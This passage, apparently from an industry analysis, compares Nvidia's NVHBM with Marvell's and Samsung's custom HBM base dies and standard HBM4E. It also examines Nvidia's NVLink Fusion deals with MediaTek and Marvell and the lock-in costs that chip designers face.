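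| Bandwidth | 20 terabits per second per millimetre of processor edge, four times the figure for standard HBM in 2024 | Up to 30% more per stack |

A stack that delivers 4 TB/s (32 terabits per second) would need 1.6 mm of the processor's edge at Marvell's density, compared with 6.4 mm at the 2024 density of standard HBM.

Marvell's 33% figure assumes that designers use the freed edge for up to a third more stacks. That looks optimistic because, as with NVHBM, a smaller interface doesn't make the stacks narrower. SK hynix's HBM4 stack is at least 11 mm wide, and the largest die that can be printed is 33 mm on its longest side, so at most three stacks fit along it. Going from six stacks to eight would mean fitting four along each of two sides, which would have to be at least 44 mm long. The claim can hold only for a chip whose edges aren't already full of stacks.

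Marvell emphasised fitting the memory to each chip more than Nvidia did. For a small inference chip in a city data centre, Marvell suggests using the smaller interface to shrink the compute die, which saves money and power. For a large training cluster, the designer could instead use the space to add interfaces and bandwidth. NVHBM has one standard design, so a partner can presumably choose how many stacks to use but change little about the base die inside them.

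Marvell still offers custom HBM, and its claims have grown. Quartr's *Marvell Technology (MRVL) Investor Update summary* (2026) reports 1.7 times the compute area and 75% less power for the memory interface. The area figure is hard to believe for an ordinary chip. To free that much space, the interface would have had to fill 41% of the original compute die, even if custom HBM removed it completely. Marvell may be comparing whole packages instead.

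In an interview at the 2026 Six Five Summit, Marvell's Will Chu named custom HBM as one of several ways to relieve the shortage of memory next to the processor. Wallstreetcn's *AI Infrastructure Hits a Wall* (2026), a Chinese report with a transcript, lists the others as denser SRAM, DRAM stacked directly on the processor, and extra memory that the processor reaches over a slower link. One Marvell product of the last kind holds 32 TB in a separate box in the rack.

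Marvell doesn't appear to have named a customer or a chip that uses its custom HBM. According to Counterpoint Research, Nvidia differs from Marvell mainly in having a named customer and a rack for the chips to go in. But cloud companies often keep their suppliers' work confidential, so Marvell could have a customer it can't name.

In a December 2024 interview published by Marvell, Samsung's In Dong Kim predicted that custom HBM would make up most of the HBM market by 2027 or 2028, while Sunny Kang of SK hynix expected it to become mainstream around 2029. Kang's date now looks more realistic, since even standard HBM4E won't enter mass production until 2027.

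### Samsung wants to put more into the base die

A few days before Nvidia announced NVHBM, Samsung presented its own three-phase plan for the base die at Hot Chips. Phase one resembles NVHBM, with the memory controller in the base die and a compact link in place of the standard PHY. Deep News reports that most of Samsung's customers are exploring this step, and that Samsung currently prefers proprietary links to the open UCIe standard, which it considers larger and less power-efficient. A proprietary link could make a chip designer dependent on Samsung, even if the designer chose Samsung's version to avoid relying on Nvidia.

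Phase two uses the space left over on the base die. Samsung proposes to put additional controllers and PHYs along the die's outer edge, facing away from the processor, and connect a second tier of memory there. Deep News names two candidates, LPDDR (the DRAM used in phones) and high-bandwidth flash. Either would give the chip more memory capacity, for example to hold the KV caches of users who are between messages. ServeTheHome reports that Samsung expects this tier to be faster than memory attached over PCI Express. It would still share the link between the base die and the processor with the HBM.

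Samsung also wants the base die to do some arithmetic, in a version it calls aHBM. The base die would handle attention during text generation, while the processor would still handle prefill and the feed-forward layers. In the earlier example with eight users, each step reads 40 GB of weights and 80 GB of KV cache. If the base dies processed the cache and returned only the results, traffic over the link would fall by about two thirds. The DRAM would still have to read all 120 GB, so the step would get much faster only if the base die could read the DRAM faster than the link can carry data. Heat also limits how much arithmetic the base die can do.

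Phase three, zHBM, stacks the DRAM directly on the processor, which removes the interposer and the link across it. Samsung is targeting about 70% less DRAM power than HBM5 and 2.3 times the data rate of HBM4E, according to Financial News. Deep News reports that heat currently limits such a stack to about four layers. With the 4 GB dies in Samsung's HBM4E samples, four layers would hold 16 GB, compared with 48 GB in a twelve-layer stack.

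zHBM is probably many years away, but it matters to anyone choosing an interface now. It would need neither a JEDEC PHY nor a link like Nvidia's, so the engineering that a company puts into either could become obsolete if memory moves on top of the processor.

### The options compared

| Option | Who designs the controller | Choice of memory suppliers | Dependence on one vendor | Readiness in December 2026 |
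|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard HBM4E | The XPU designer, or a firm that sells ready-made controllers | Three makers | Low | Samples available; mass production from 2027 |
| Custom base die from a design house such as Marvell | The design house, with its customer | Up to three, each with its own testing | High, on the design house | On offer since 2024; no publicly named chip |
| Custom base die from a memory maker such as Samsung | The memory maker or the XPU designer | Usually one | High, on the memory maker | In development |
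| NVHBM | Nvidia | Several promised, none named | High, on Nvidia | No shipping date |
| Qualcomm's HBC; Intel's XBM and ZAM | Probably Qualcomm or Intel | Unclear | Probably high | Unclear |

Standard HBM4E is the safest choice for a chip that has to enter production in 2027. The custom designs make more sense for later chips, and some cloud companies may already be working on them. In February 2026, a Samsung executive said the company was discussing custom HBM with customers, according to The Asia Business Daily. The executive didn't name any customers, but one may be Meta, according to the headline of Design & Reuse's *Samsung Reportedly Developing Custom HBM4E for Meta, Plans 2nm Base Die Production*.

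The entries for Qualcomm and Intel are mostly inference. Counterpoint Research groups Qualcomm's High Bandwidth Compute (HBC) with Intel's XBM and ZAM as attempts to overcome the memory bottleneck through new structures and packaging, and it contrasts Intel's designs with TSMC's CoWoS. A company that chose HBC, XBM or ZAM would probably have to design its whole package around it, which is a bigger commitment than changing the base die under ordinary DRAM.

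### Why Nvidia sells memory technology to its rivals

Counterpoint Research argues that the compute die is the only part of an accelerator that cloud companies insist on owning. Nvidia can sell them the network, the rack, the system design, the software and the memory technology, and so earn money from a chip it didn't build. Weng, writing for DIGITIMES, reaches a similar conclusion but puts more weight on control over how custom chips connect than on income.

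Marvell is competing for the same business. Chu said in the Six Five interview that each XPU creates openings for three or four other custom chips around it. According to Quartr, Marvell has thirteen design wins for these additional chips and five for XPUs.

The strategy has a risk for Nvidia, because better memory makes its customers' chips better substitutes for its GPUs. Suppose Nvidia earns $20,000 on each GPU and $2,000 on the parts around each XPU, and that cloud companies would build 1 million XPUs with or without its help. If all of them used Nvidia's parts, it would earn $2 billion. It loses $18,000 whenever the better parts persuade a customer to build an XPU instead of buying a GPU, so it breaks even at

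1,000,000 × 2,000 ÷ 18,000 ≈ 111,000

lost GPU sales. The figures are invented, but they show that selling to rivals pays only if most of the rival chips would exist anyway. That seems a reasonable bet in 2026. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA and Mediatek Ink $3.5B Investment Deal, Accelerate NVLink Fusion Adoption* points to chips from Google, Meta and OpenAI as signs that large AI companies are preparing to go their own way, and describes Nvidia as hedging in response.

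The network may matter more to Nvidia than the memory. IEEE ComSoc's *Nvidia–MediaTek Deepen AI Platform Collaboration* interprets NVLink Fusion as a way to keep custom chips on Nvidia's network instead of letting them move to open alternatives. Marvell's Dave Lazovsky, interviewed alongside Chu, said that some companies favour Ethernet for connecting their accelerators, others favour UALink, an open network similar to NVLink, and one is deploying its own network. A company that would otherwise be happy with UALink now has to give up NVHBM to use it, unless Nvidia's terms are looser than they appear.

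Counterpoint's argument is convincing for the network and the rack, which Nvidia already sells. But for memory, it depends on a source of income, such as a licence fee, that Nvidia hasn't announced.

### MediaTek, Marvell and Broadcom

Many cloud companies hire a design house to turn their XPU architecture into a chip that a foundry can make, so Nvidia can reach more of these companies by persuading the design houses.

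Nvidia (2026) announced on 31 August, five days after unveiling NVHBM, that the Taiwanese chip company MediaTek would adopt NVLink Fusion. Nvidia (2025) had already named MediaTek as one of the programme's first partners, but MediaTek will now offer the platform, including NVHBM, as a starting point for its own XPU customers. Counterpoint Research says this turns NVHBM from an architecture with one customer into a platform with a sales channel.

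At the same time, Nvidia bought $3.5 billion of MediaTek's convertible bonds, loans that the lender can exchange for shares. ServeTheHome puts Nvidia's profit in its latest quarter at nearly $60 billion, so the investment equals less than six days' profit.

In GamesBeat's *Nvidia to invest $3.5B in MediaTek for AI edge-to-cloud computing*, the analyst Ryan Shrout argues that the deal will be worth more than $3.5 billion to Nvidia over time, because Nvidia can earn money even when it loses the processor sale. He reports that MediaTek expects the custom AI chip market to be worth about $80 billion in 2027 and aims for 15% to 20% of it, or $12 billion to $16 billion.

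Only part of this business is likely to use Nvidia's technology. Another analyst, Patrick Moorhead, notes in the same article that MediaTek can offer NVLink to its customers "if they wish". MediaTek also helps design Google's TPUs, and Google already has its own network for connecting them.

Marvell's position is more complicated because it has a competing memory design. In March 2026, Nvidia invested $2 billion in Marvell, which agreed to supply custom XPUs and networking compatible with NVLink Fusion (Marvell, 2026). The agreement predates NVHBM, and the announcement doesn't mention memory. In *NVLink licensing reshapes semiconductor alliance; potential Broadcom truce*, an analysis for DIGITIMES, Liang points out that the agreement doesn't necessarily commit Marvell to Nvidia's switches.

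Marvell could in principle offer customers either NVHBM or its own custom HBM. It has also kept working with companies outside Nvidia's programme. In August, six days before the NVHBM announcement, it expanded an agreement with Google to develop chips that work alongside the TPU, according to Evertiq's *Marvell and Google expand custom silicon partnership* (2026).

Broadcom, which designs custom accelerators and network chips, is not on Nvidia's list of NVLink Fusion partners. Counterpoint Research thinks NVHBM both hurts and helps Broadcom. Nvidia now competes for the same customers with a base die that Broadcom can't match, but Broadcom is the only large design house left for customers that want to avoid Nvidia. A Broadcom customer could still ask a memory maker for a custom base die.

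Broadcom has given investors no sign that it plans to join. On its earnings call for the third quarter of fiscal 2026, it said that customers had begun using its Ethernet-based Tomahawk Ultra switches in clusters of XPUs and GPUs. StatementDog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese summary and transcript of the call, also reports that Broadcom listed HBM among the supplies limiting its growth and expects rising memory costs to squeeze its margins. More HBM at a lower price might therefore help Broadcom more than a better base die would.

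AMD is missing from Nvidia's list too, which is unsurprising because it sells its own GPUs. Patel and colleagues reported in August 2025 that both AMD and OpenAI had plans for custom HBM. Intel is on the list even though it is developing its own memory designs.

### How hard would it be to leave?

A chip designed for NVHBM can't switch to standard HBM4E without a redesign, because its compute die has Nvidia's interface along the edge and no controller or PHY for a JEDEC stack. The designer would have to lay out that part of the die again, pay for new masks, and test the new chip with the new memory, which would probably take more than a year.

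This would give Nvidia a strong position in any later dispute over terms. In the earlier example of shared development costs, a partner that needs 2 million stacks saves $182 per stack by using Nvidia's design, or $82 if Nvidia charges a fee of $100 per stack. Suppose leaving NVHBM would cost the partner $1 billion in redesign and lost time, or $500 per stack. Once committed to the design, the partner would lose less by accepting a $400 fee increase than by leaving, even though the increase is almost five times the $82 saving. Halfway through production, the same $1 billion would be spread over only the 1 million stacks still to be bought, or $1,000 per stack.

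A partner can protect itself by agreeing on prices and quantities before it designs the chip. Quantities matter as much as prices because, if Nvidia's own GPUs use the same stacks, the partner could have to compete with Nvidia for scarce memory. The partner also has to share some of its plans with Nvidia, including roughly when its competing chip will arrive and how much memory the chip needs.

A designer could keep the option of switching between standard HBM and NVHBM, but this would be expensive. One way is to put both interfaces on the compute die. In Yogananda and Li's model, the standard PHY takes 20 mm² per stack and the narrow link 4.9 mm², so a die with both would use about 25% more area for memory interfaces than one with only the standard PHY, even though NVHBM is meant to reduce that area. Another way is to put the memory interface on a small separate die, so that only that die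 has to be replaced when the memory changes. This adds silicon, a packaging step and another link for the data to cross.

Other custom designs have the same problem. Tom's Hardware noted in 2024 that Marvell's version also needs its own controller, interface and base die because it is outside the JEDEC standard. Unlike Nvidia, though, Marvell doesn't sell a GPU that competes with its customers' chips, so it has less to gain if one of those chips fails.

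### What a partner gets in return

How much engineering work NVHBM saves depends on what a company would do otherwise. To make its own custom base die, a company has to design a controller and a link, adapt the die to each maker's DRAM, and qualify every version. Nvidia says in its technical post that it offers base dies the memory makers have already validated, and its announcement with MediaTek extends the offer to packaging, manufacturing and the rack. This could determine whether a small chip company can use custom memory at all. d-Matrix, a start-up that designs inference chips, has joined NVLink Fusion, although that doesn't mean it will use NVHBM.

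The saving is much smaller when compared with standard HBM4E. A designer can buy a ready-made controller from a company such as Rambus and a PHY from one such as GUC, and the JEDEC standard already lets the designer use stacks from several makers. The case for NVHBM over standard memory therefore depends mainly on its performance, which Nvidia has yet to demonstrate.

A cloud company can also use NVHBM in only some of its chips. It might choose NVHBM for an inference chip that mostly generates text and keep standard HBM4E for a training chip. If Nvidia then raised its fee or couldn't deliver enough stacks, the company could move some work to the HBM4E chip, provided its software runs on both. It would have to maintain two memory interfaces and place smaller orders for each kind of stack, which a company as large as Amazon can afford more easily than a start-up.

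The company can also choose again with each new compute die. Moving back to standard memory would be far cheaper when the designers are starting a new chip anyway. The network is harder to replace because switches and racks can stay in a data centre through several generations of chips. A company that joins NVLink Fusion for the memory might be able to drop NVHBM after one chip but need NVLink for longer.

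Amazon's public position leaves it free to do any of this. In Nvidia's announcement, Nafea Bshara of Annapurna Labs doesn't promise to use NVHBM throughout the Trainium line or to stop buying standard HBM. Amazon pairs Trainium3 with an SRAM chip, so it is willing to use different kinds of memory for different work, and NVHBM could be another.
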